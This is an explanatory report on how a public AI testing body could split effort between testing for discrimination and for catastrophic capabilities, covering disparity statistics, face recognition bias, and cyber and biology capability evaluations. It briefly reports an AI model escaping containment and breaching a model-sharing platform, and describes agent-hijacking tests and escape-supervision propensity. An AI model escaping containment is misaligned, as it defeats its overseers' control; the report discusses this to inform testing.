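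The format of the question may also have contributed. Someone with 100 points to distribute cannot easily express a chance of one in 10,000. One expert thought it unlikely that toxic content alone would cause a catastrophe within five years, but still gave it a small probability. If many people did the same, that could help explain why every risk on the list, including the cultural devaluation of human work, came out above 5%.

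In the illustrative case, the ranking flips at a yearly probability of 2%, which compounds to about 9.6% over five years. The panel's figures for dangerous capabilities are above this in both scenarios, so anyone who took them at face value would rank catastrophe first. With mitigations, however, the margin is only about two percentage points. This is small compared with the uncertainty about calibration, so the panel's figures are not enough to settle the ranking.

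Press coverage of the results left out some of the caveats. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm that might kill millions. But the experts could also count a loss of $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of privacy as catastrophic, so the experts' 21.5% estimate is not the chance of mass deaths.

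Both harms also raise the question of what to compare AI with. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If they hardly changed, AI might only have become associated with risks that existed anyway. One of the panel's experts raised a similar question about discrimination. Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss transplants and may die waiting. The expert estimated the toll at dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. How many of those deaths to attribute to the formulas depends on what would replace them, which might be an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance does not cover.

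Risk rankings can change with the panel and the question. An earlier Delphi study by SHERPA, a European project on the ethics of AI, asked about ethics and human rights. In the first round, the four issues that stood out most were discrimination, opaque systems, loss of privacy and decisions made without people. Within the 2026 panel, overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when Saeri and colleagues let all the experts choose their three greatest concerns.

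The order is different again in news coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news articles in 27 countries. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal and other rights, while existential risks came fifth of six. The amount of coverage a harm receives is a poor measure of its size, because journalists cannot report on victims of a disaster that has not happened. But Allaham and colleagues reasonably object that specialists on expert panels can miss harms that only the affected people experience. An agency that relies on a panel should therefore choose its members as carefully as it designs the questions.

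### Ranking by deliberation

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar problem in the 1980s. It had to deal with cancer, dying lakes, toxic waste and a thinning ozone layer, but had no common unit for measuring them. Its administrator, Lee Thomas, asked about 75 senior managers and specialists to compare 31 environmental problems. They published the results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*.

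The staff divided the harms into four types: cancer, other damage to health, damage to nature, and damage to welfare, such as ruined buildings or lost recreation. They ranked the problems separately for each type, using data where they had it and judgement where they did not. They did not combine the four lists, so they avoided the hardest part of the ranking, which was comparing different types of harm, such as cancer and damage to a lake. A body that ranks discrimination and catastrophe on separate lists would also leave that comparison undone.

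The staff also ranked the risk that remained under existing controls. A problem could therefore rank low because the agency was already spending heavily to contain it, and cutting that spending could bring it back. The same would apply to discrimination if civil rights law were the main thing keeping it down. The staff also left out how easy each problem was to fix and how fairly the harm was distributed.

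They found that the EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the staff's own estimates of risk. Old hazardous waste sites attracted a lot of money and public concern but came fairly low in most of the rankings. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, ranked high but got much less attention.

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the work. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board's outside experts recommended that the EPA aim its efforts where they could reduce risk the most, give damage to nature as much weight as damage to health, and reflect these priorities in its budget.

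The EPA's budget changed little. Congress decided most of the agency's spending through separate laws on air, water and waste, and voters near a toxic dump cared more about the dump than about how it ranked. Superfund, the programme for cleaning up old waste sites, still received well over $1 billion a year in the early 1990s. The EPA also had little legal power over indoor air, so it could not simply move the money there. Congress passed laws on radon in 1988 and on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990, but both issues had support of their own, so it is hard to credit the ranking with either. Many states and cities ran their own versions of the exercise with EPA help, often with more public participation.

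Critics said the method could hide injustice. A problem with a low national average risk may be severe for the people who live beside it. Robert Bullard, a sociologist who had documented how often polluting sites ended up in Black neighbourhoods, argued that environmental protection was unequal and that priorities should take account of who faced the risk.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later developed a procedure that dealt with some of these objections, described in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Florig et al., 2001). The organisers first define the risks and decide which features of each one matter. They then write a short, standard summary sheet for every risk. Participants study the sheets and rank the risks on their own, discuss them in a group, and rank them again. They also state how much weight they give to each feature. The organisers calculate the ranking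 those weights imply, so that participants can see whether it agrees with the one they chose directly. Finally, the organisers report the rankings and the remaining disagreements.

The test case was an imaginary middle school, where the risks included bus accidents, food poisoning and lightning. The sheets listed the chance of death for an average student, the chance for the student at highest risk, and the greatest number of deaths in a single episode. Separate figures are useful to an agency that evaluates both discrimination and catastrophic risks, because an average can hide both. The last two figures on the sheets correspond to concerns about discrimination and catastrophe, respectively.

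In a companion paper, the team tried the procedure on 218 risk managers. The rankings people chose directly were reasonably consistent with those their weights implied. Individuals and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which features mattered most. This agreement is encouraging for a body whose constituencies have different values. But the risks were those of a middle school, for which accident statistics exist, and nobody's budget depended on the outcome. A sheet for AI-assisted mass killing would have to give such a wide range of probabilities that participants might fall back on what they already believed. Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis later applied the approach to ten homeland security hazards, from hurricanes to nuclear terrorism, so it can be used on a mix of frequent and unprecedented harms.

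The EPA's experience suggests that an agency should find out what it has the power to change before it ranks risks. NIST has an advantage because Congress gave it one broad instruction covering both safety and bias. But if its funding is earmarked for specific purposes, even a good ranking will not redirect that money.

### Rights as limits

All the methods so far allow a large enough benefit to outweigh any harm. Many lawyers and philosophers think this is the wrong way to treat discrimination. Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over arguments about the general good, and Robert Nozick called them "side constraints", or limits on what people may do in pursuit of their goals. On this view, an employer may not turn away Black applicants to raise profits, however large the gain, and an agency may not excuse illegal bias in a hiring tool by arguing that the money for testing it would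 do more good elsewhere.

To apply this idea, a public body would identify the rights that AI systems could violate, decide what evidence would reveal a violation, and test for it before ranking other risks. One practical advantage is that the rejected 60-year-old does not have to prove that age discrimination is worse than a pandemic. The approach also protects small groups, whose losses may be small in a national total. LDF's request that NIST call algorithmic discrimination unlawful fits this approach.

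The legal limits are less firm than the theory requires. US law often allows a practice that harms one group more than another if the employer has a good enough business reason. The limits are weaker still for age, because two federal appeals courts have ruled that job applicants, unlike existing employees, cannot use the main age discrimination law to challenge a neutral-looking practice for its unequal effects. Where those rulings apply, older applicants could lose 180 interviews to a biased tool and have no federal claim of that kind. An agency that tested only for clear legal violations might then have no reason to test the tool.

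Rights are also hard to apply when violations are uncertain. Almost any AI system has some chance of violating somebody's rights. Forbidding any such chance would rule out almost every system, while allowing some chance means choosing a threshold, which requires the weighing that the approach was supposed to avoid. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith set out this problem for absolute moral rules in 2006. It matters for testing because a disparity test examines only a sample of decisions, so it can only provide evidence that a violation is more or less likely.

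Appealing to rights does not necessarily put discrimination first either. People also have a right to life, and governments in Europe must take reasonable steps to protect it from dangers they know about. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had failed in this duty. A methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul had killed 39 people about two years after an expert report warned of the danger. A government that ignored good evidence that an AI model was dangerous might face a similar complaint.

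Rights are most useful for setting a minimum. They can justify a rule that the agency always does some testing for discrimination, whatever the estimates of expected harm, but they don't determine how large that minimum should be or how to spend the rest of the budget.

### What the next dollar changes

People often mistake a ranking of risks for a ranking of programmes. According to Saeri and colleagues' summary, ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by probability and impact and then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. Dividing effort this way can waste money, because a large risk may be hard to reduce and a smaller one easy.

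Suppose *p* is 1% in the illustrative case. Discrimination still costs $2 billion a year, and the expected cost of catastrophe is $1 billion, so the proportional rule would give discrimination two-thirds of the budget. Now suppose the agency can choose between two $10 million programmes, one that cuts discrimination by 5% and one that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10%.

| | Expected cost a year | Reduction | Saving from $10 million |
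|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination programme | $2 billion | 5% | $100 million |
| Catastrophe programme | $1 billion | 10% | $100 million |

The programmes are equally good, although one risk is twice the size of the other. If the catastrophe programme cut its risk by 15%, it would be the better choice even though it addressed the smaller risk.

Both programmes are also likely to produce smaller gains as they grow, since a sensible agency runs its most useful tests first. Suppose the first $5 million in either programme saves $70 million and the next $5 million saves $30 million. An agency with $10 million would save $100 million by putting it all into one programme and $140 million by splitting it evenly. This is a good argument for doing some of both, even if people disagree about which risk is worse.

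However, a test helps only if someone acts differently because of the result. If developers act on half of the agency's findings, a programme that could have saved $100 million saves about $50 million. For a body that cannot order anyone to fix a system, the chance that someone will act may matter as much as the size of the risk. The agency also has to consider what would happen without it. Repeating a good test for bioweapons knowledge that a developer already runs adds little, as does retesting a hiring tool that a competent outside auditor has just checked.

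This was essentially what the EPA's advisers recommended in 1990. It is the best guide to spending in principle, but applying it takes even more guesswork than estimating expected harm. An agency can compare shortlists before and after a discrimination programme to see whether the gap between younger and older applicants has narrowed, but nobody can observe a 10% fall in the probability of something that has never happened. Officials who want visible results would therefore tend to favour work on discrimination, while officials willing to accept a bold estimate could justify almost any spending on catastrophic risks.

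The Delphi study cannot fill this gap. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which measures would work or what they would cost. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about ten percentage points between the two scenarios. This risk may be unusually easy to reduce, but Saeri and colleagues point out that it also started high, so it had further to fall, and that mitigation may already be under way.

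An agency could compare the two kinds of risk more honestly by recording what happens after each test, such as whether a developer delayed a release, changed a safeguard or withdrew a product, or whether an employer stopped using a tool. These are imperfect signs of reduced harm, but staff can count them for both kinds of risk.

### Which should come first?

Supporters of putting present harms first can point to people who are already being hurt. One expert in the Delphi study was most concerned about unequal performance, online misinformation and fraud, because they were already happening and did not "depend on speculative breakthroughs". The examples included biased systems in court risk assessments, organ allocation and medical triage. Tests for such harms can use real decisions, so testers can discover their mistakes and improve. Known victims also have a claim to help that does not depend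 on a forecast. And if officials divide money according to probabilities that nobody can check, whoever offers the most alarming figure has an advantage.

The main reply is that a record of past harm leaves out disasters that have not happened yet, some of which would be irreversible. Known harms may also need less new measurement. If auditors have already shown that a tool is biased, the next dollar might do more good in enforcement than in another test. The evidence on dangerous systems also includes an actual failure of control, though one far short of a catastrophe. Axios reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had broken out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

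The best argument for putting catastrophe first is Price's principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals similarly accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. Price criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" while AI posed risks in the present. In his view, those who want to dismiss the danger need a much stronger case than those who want to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing it could lead to billions of deaths. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk.

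One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by describing a big enough disaster, however far-fetched. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price answers that the problem does not apply here because AI experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. The Delphi figures support this claim about what experts believe, though the calibration of those estimates is in doubt.

A stronger objection is that Price's principle shows only that an agency should take catastrophe seriously, not that it should put catastrophe first. A hospital can accept false alarms because checking a healthy patient costs relatively little. But when an agency with a fixed budget investigates a false alarm, its staff miss whatever they would have found elsewhere, such as a tool that rejects thousands of older applicants. The principle also applies to discrimination if there is a 5% to 10% chance that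 it will become catastrophic. Price himself argues for a joined-up approach to present harms and catastrophic risks, partly to avoid inefficient specialisation.

Neither argument justifies giving one harm the whole agenda or produces a precise split. An agency could reasonably guarantee a minimum amount of testing for discrimination, to protect people's rights, and for catastrophe, because of the harm that missing a warning could cause. It could divide the remaining money by asking which programme would change more decisions, and publish the probabilities it assumed. Someone who thinks *p* is 0.1% or 5% could then redo the calculation and see how much of the plan would change.

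## Testing for discrimination

A body that funds discrimination testing still has to decide what to compare. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but it doesn't specify a measure. Most testers use some form of disparity test. The arithmetic is simple, and most disputes are about the choices made before the calculation.

### Setting up a disparity test

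The tester starts by choosing a single decision to test. Hiring usually involves an advertisement, a first screening, an interview and an offer. A screening tool that passes men and women at the same rate can look fair even if the advertisement reached mostly men. In the examples below, the decision is whether a tool passes an applicant on to an interview.

Testers must next choose which groups to compare. Comparing men with women and, separately, Black applicants with white applicants can miss that a tool works badly only for Black women. Comparing smaller groups can reveal such patterns, but chance affects the results more. Someone who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the tool is perfectly fair.

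The outcome is harder to choose. The tester can easily record whether the tool passed someone, but to know whether it was right, the tester must know whether that person could have done the job. Employers learn that only about the people they hire. They may use supervisors' ratings as evidence, but then any bias in the ratings becomes part of the standard for judging the tool.

The tester also needs a measure. These are the common ones, as they apply to hiring.

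| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | applicants passed ÷ all applicants |
| Selection-rate ratio | one group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate |
| False positive rate | unsuitable applicants passed ÷ all unsuitable applicants |
| False negative rate | suitable applicants rejected ÷ all suitable applicants |
| Gap in either error rate | one group's rate − the other group's rate |

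A tool generally cannot be equal on all of these measures when the groups' base rates differ, meaning that a larger share of one group is suitable. The main exception is a tool that makes no mistakes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A are suitable, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. The tool passes 80% of the suitable people in each group, and 80% of the people it passes in each group are suitable. In group A it passes 400 suitable people and 100 unsuitable ones, a false positive rate of 20% (100 of 500). In group B it passes 160 suitable people and 40 unsuitable ones, a false positive rate of 5% (40 of 800). The false positive rate equals *b*/(1−*b*) × (1−*v*)/*v* × (1 − false negative rate), where *b* is the base rate and *v* is the share of passed applicants who are suitable. So if *v* and the false negative rate are the same in both groups but *b* is not, the false positive rates must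 differ. Chouldechova derived this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related one in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

The conflict had already come up in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Because both claims could be true, more testing could not resolve the argument, and someone had to decide which kind of equality mattered more.

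### A worked example

A screening tool passes 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 42 of 200 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio is 0.70.

Under guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, a selection procedure generally shows evidence of adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group if the ratio of that group's selection rate to the highest group's rate is below four-fifths (0.80). The guidelines do not cover age. A ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate further but does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The federal government has retreated from enforcing adverse-impact claims since 2025, but the ratio is still a convenient first check.

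The next step is to ask whether chance could explain the gap of 9 percentage points. Across both groups, the tool passed 102 of 400 people, or 25.5%. If it treated the groups alike, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 4.4 points. Dividing 9 by the unrounded standard error gives z ≈ 2.06 and a p-value of about 0.04, which means a fair tool would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time.

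The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.5 to 17.5 points for the gap and about 0.50 to 0.99 for the ratio. The data therefore suggest that the tool favours the first group, but they do not establish that the true ratio is below four-fifths.

The two checks can also give conflicting results. If a tool passes 3 of 10 people from one group and 2 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.67, but the groups differ by only one person. Selection rates of 30% and 25% give a ratio of 0.83, which is above four-fifths. But if the tool screens 100,000 people from each group, 5,000 fewer people in the second group get an interview. A tester needs about 1,250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 5-point gap. Many employers would take years to collect that many applications for one type of job, so a public body has good reason to test widely used tools on pooled data.

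### Finding the cause

An employer cannot tell from a gap between groups what to fix. NIST's 2022 publication on bias, SP 1270, divides the possible causes into systemic, statistical and human bias. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) quotes NIST's definitions.

Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures and practices that favour some groups over others. If a firm has always recruited from a few universities, its records contain this bias before anyone trains a model on them. Statistical bias arises when the sample does not represent the population. For example, a tool trained on data from very few older applicants may score them inaccurately. Human bias comes from mental shortcuts, as when a recruiter trusts a high score and stops reading the CV.

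A remedy for one cause of discrimination may do nothing about another. Collecting more of the firm's past decisions could reduce statistical bias, but the model would copy the firm's old preferences more accurately. NIST warned in SP 1270 that a developer could correct the statistical bias in a dataset, build a highly accurate algorithm and still harm a social group. It also doubted that adding a human reviewer would be enough, since reviewers have their own biases.

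NIST therefore recommended a "socio-technical" approach, in which developers study the people and organisations around a system as well as its data. It described this wider search for causes as a core message of the publication. This is good advice for investigating a gap, but it does not show how to calculate how much of the gap each cause produced. NIST called the document "a first step".

### Face recognition

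NIST's best-developed tests for disparities are of face recognition software. The software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system reports a match. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people.

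In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from US police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The mugshots came with records of race. For the other images they had country of birth instead, which they used as a proxy for race, so they limited that analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

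Grother and colleagues applied one threshold to everybody, as a real system normally does, and reported both false positives and false negatives for each group. Most earlier academic studies held the false positive rate constant and compared false negatives, which hid differences in false positives.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In the application photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rate. Women had more false positives than men, and the oldest and youngest people had more than the middle-aged.

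Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the disparity depends partly on how developers train their systems. Some very accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. Buyers can therefore choose a product with a smaller disparity if someone publishes results for each algorithm.

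NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which is now published continuously, lists each face recognition algorithm's best and worst error rates across demographic groups, along with several summaries of how much the rates vary. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports that leading algorithms are very accurate but that their errors are still generally spread unevenly across groups. One algorithm falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. In September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps remained.

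Small error rates matter because a search may compare one face with all the faces in a huge database. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm that falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. If the police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, they can expect about 200 false alarms for the women and eight for the men, although women make up only a fifth of the database.

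The make-up of the database can also distort a comparison. In NIST's test, one algorithm produced false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. But the database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so there were 3.4 times as many chances to make a mistake with East Asian women. After adjusting for this with NIST's approximate method, the rate for East Asian women is still about 60 times as high. For another algorithm in the same test, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

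Even with complete data, two reasonable summary scores can rank products differently. Suppose one algorithm has false match rates of 1, 1, 1 and 10 per million in four groups, and another has rates of 1, 10, 10 and 12. Dividing the worst rate by the best gives 10 for the first algorithm and 12 for the second, so the first looks fairer. NIST also divides the worst rate by the geometric mean, a type of average suited to quantities that differ by multiples. That gives 5.6 for the first and 2.0 for the second, so the second looks fairer, even though it makes more mistakes overall. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that researchers at Fime, a testing company, and their academic partners found no single fairness metric that could reliably assess demographic bias. A standards body should therefore publish the rate for each group beside any summary score.

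### Language models in hiring and medicine

Auditors can test a language model for discrimination by having it score the same CV thousands of times, changing only the details that suggest a person's sex or race. Because everything else is constant, a consistent difference in the scores must come from those details. This experiment would be hard to run on a human recruiter.

An, Huang and colleagues used this approach in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned social identities for entry-level jobs. The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar qualifications, but lower scores to Black men. At a given cut-off score, the differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

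An ordinary disparity test would often miss a gap that small. If one group's selection rate is 30% and another's is 28%, the ratio is 0.93, well above the four-fifths threshold. A tester would need about 8,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap in an employer's files. An audit with artificial CVs can reach that number cheaply.

*Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (Omar et al., 2025) found some much larger effects in medicine. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case appeared in 32 versions, one with no social details and 31 that described the patient as belonging to different groups. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors considered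 necessary. They also recommended advanced scans such as MRI more often for patients described as high-income.

The medical results show why testers need to choose their measure carefully. If a tester counted only how often the models offered treatment, some groups that received unnecessary assessments would seem to be doing well. Omar and colleagues avoided this by comparing the models' answers with doctors' judgements and with the answers to the version that had no social details.

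Both audits tested models that developers have since replaced, so the results do not cover the models of December 2026. But an agency could reuse the audit designs whenever a new model comes out.

### When the group data are missing

Many organisations do not record applicants' race or disability, and some applicants decline to disclose them. Testers then have to guess from names, postcodes or other clues, and their mistakes usually make a disparity look smaller. If the tester in the worked example assigns a random 20% of each group to the other group, the observed selection rates become 28.2% and 22.8%. The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, which meets the four-fifths guideline even though the tool's selections have not changed.

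Even a very large dataset can have too little data on some groups. NIST's analysis of iris recognition covered 311,452 searches but left out results for races other than white and black because the samples were too small. When NIST uses country of birth in its face tests, it leaves out countries such as France, Britain and the United States, where birthplace is a poor guide to ethnicity, so the results provide little direct evidence about minorities born there.

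The AI RMF calls for documenting unmeasured risks. For a disparity test, this should mean listing the groups the tester could not assess. Otherwise readers may take a missing result as a sign that the tool is fair.

### When the test does not match real use

A model can pass a discrimination test in the laboratory and still discriminate once a customer changes its instructions. Karvonen and Marks showed this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). In simple hiring tests, an instruction to avoid bias removed most of it. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An and colleagues had found a bias against Black men, so the direction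 of the bias can depend on the model and the prompt.

The quality of photographs can also affect which groups have more false negatives. In the 2019 study, Black and white Americans had the lowest false negative rates in mugshots, which police take with standard equipment. In the poorer images from border crossings, false negatives were generally higher among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Critics have since objected that NIST's test images are too good to represent real conditions. NIST accepts that bad photographs raise false negatives and that it cannot reproduce every kind, but replies that large disparities in false positives occur even with good images, so the criticism does not undermine its main finding.

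The AI RMF calls for tests in conditions similar to those in which people will use the system, and Grother and colleagues advised owners to test their algorithm on their own images. Field testing goes further by observing the system in actual use.

The size of a disparity can also depend on the operator's settings. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the country's counterpart to NIST, tested the software that police use to search for faces in a national database. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, the false positive rate at a lower threshold was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Testing at only one threshold could have missed how large the disparity became at another.

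### When the tool passes on the wrong measure

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. A report on "bias" may fail this standard because the word has many meanings, now including the "ideological bias" that federal officials want tests to detect. NIST's preferred term for a difference in error rates, "demographic differential", is more precise, but a tester can still choose a differential that hardly matters to the people affected.

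Some police face recognition systems have no threshold and return a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, for an officer to review. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, all 50 are wrong. The false positive rate is therefore 100% for every group, and the system scores as perfectly equal. Grother and colleagues pointed out that the human reviewer's response is what matters here. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches by March 2026. Someone wrongly arrested would probably care much more about how often officers arrest the wrong person, and whether this happens more often to Black people, than about the system's false positive rate.

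The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Its staff confronted customers whom the system had wrongly matched, and searched one of them, an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found more false positives in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. A test showing that the system recognised real shoplifters equally well in every group would not have measured how often it wrongly flagged other customers.

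Asking affected people which errors they fear most would help prevent such mistakes. The AI RMF tells organisations to consult affected communities about assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation can decide not to.

The British police case also shows that a good test achieves little if the people who receive the results prefer the biased system. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that officials had known of the bias for more than a year. Police forces had successfully opposed a measure to address it because the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government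 has since bought a new algorithm and says that tests found "no statistically significant" bias. That would be reassuring if the tests were large, but small tests could miss a serious disparity, so the public also needs the sample sizes and the error rate for each group.

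## Testing for catastrophic capabilities

Testers can count the applicants a hiring tool rejects, but they can't stage a real attack on a power grid to see how much a model helps. Instead they run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and in this case mostly whether it can do something dangerous. They give the model harmless tasks that resemble parts of an attack and infer from the results how dangerous it is, and most disputes about these tests are over that inference.

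### From a feared attack to a decision

Testers start by describing the steps an attacker would take to cause harm. A novice who wants to black out a region, for example, has to find a flaw in the grid operator's software, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), get from the first compromised computer to the ones that control the power supply, and finish before anyone intervenes. A model adds the most danger at the steps where the attacker would otherwise get stuck.

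Each of those steps needs a safe stand-in that a tester can score. The centre measures exploit writing with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and a model scores higher the closer it gets to taking over the program. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the centre have tested the whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

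The tester next tries to get the model's best performance by giving it suitable tools, enough computing time and several attempts, because a determined attacker will do the same. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. If the model's true success rate is 10%, a tester who ran it once would have a 90% chance of seeing it fail, while an attacker who ran it 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

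The tester compares the result with a threshold, such as a task the model must not be able to finish or a limit on how much it may raise people's success rate. It is best to set the threshold before seeing any scores, since a developer eager to release a model can usually find a reason to accept a borderline result. The centre's published reports on Chinese models in 2026 mostly omit this step. They show which models are stronger and by how many months, but do not give a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

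Finally, someone has to decide what to do with the results. Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because of the cyber risk, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Weights are the numbers that make a model work, and a developer cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. Testing such an "open-weight" model is therefore much more useful before release than after.

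### Benchmarks, red teams and trials with people

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer can run and score. It costs little to run, and other testers can repeat it on the next model. But it measures the model without the people who would use it. NIST's draft guidance from January 2026, AI 800-2, discusses when these benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of test.

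Expert red-teaming can find failures that no fixed list anticipated. But the results depend on the testers' skill and time, so a red team that finds nothing may only have been weak. The centre's tests of agent hijacking show why fixed tests are not enough. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, resisted all 31 of the publicly known attacks. When the centre used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

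An uplift trial gives the model to some people and not to others, then compares how well they perform. It comes closest to measuring how much the model would help someone misuse it, but it is also the slowest and most expensive method.

None of these methods directly measures whether a model will do something dangerous unprompted. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI testing bodies, distinguishes them from propensity evaluations, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The distinction matters for loss of control because a model would need both the ability to escape supervision and some tendency to use it.

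### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could use the models' knowledge to do hands-on laboratory work.

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested this in what is probably the most informative uplift trial so far. Hong and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without AI models. The participants attempted safe laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

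Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but chance could explain it (p = 0.059).

A model that beats most virologists on a written test therefore gave beginners no detectable help with the whole task. This is strong evidence against treating a benchmark score as a measure of danger, but much weaker evidence that the models were safe, because so few people in either group succeeded. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better, and a 7-point gain would have doubled the success rate. An agency could count the result as a pass if its threshold were 10 points, but not if it were 5. The participants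 also used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with far more capable ones.

A trial needs many people to detect a moderate effect. Suppose 20% of people succeed without a model and the agency wants to know if the model raises this to 30%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

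*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

So the agency needs about 580 people in all, nearly four times as many as Active Site had. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, it would need about 2,180 people, or 1,090 in each group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed.

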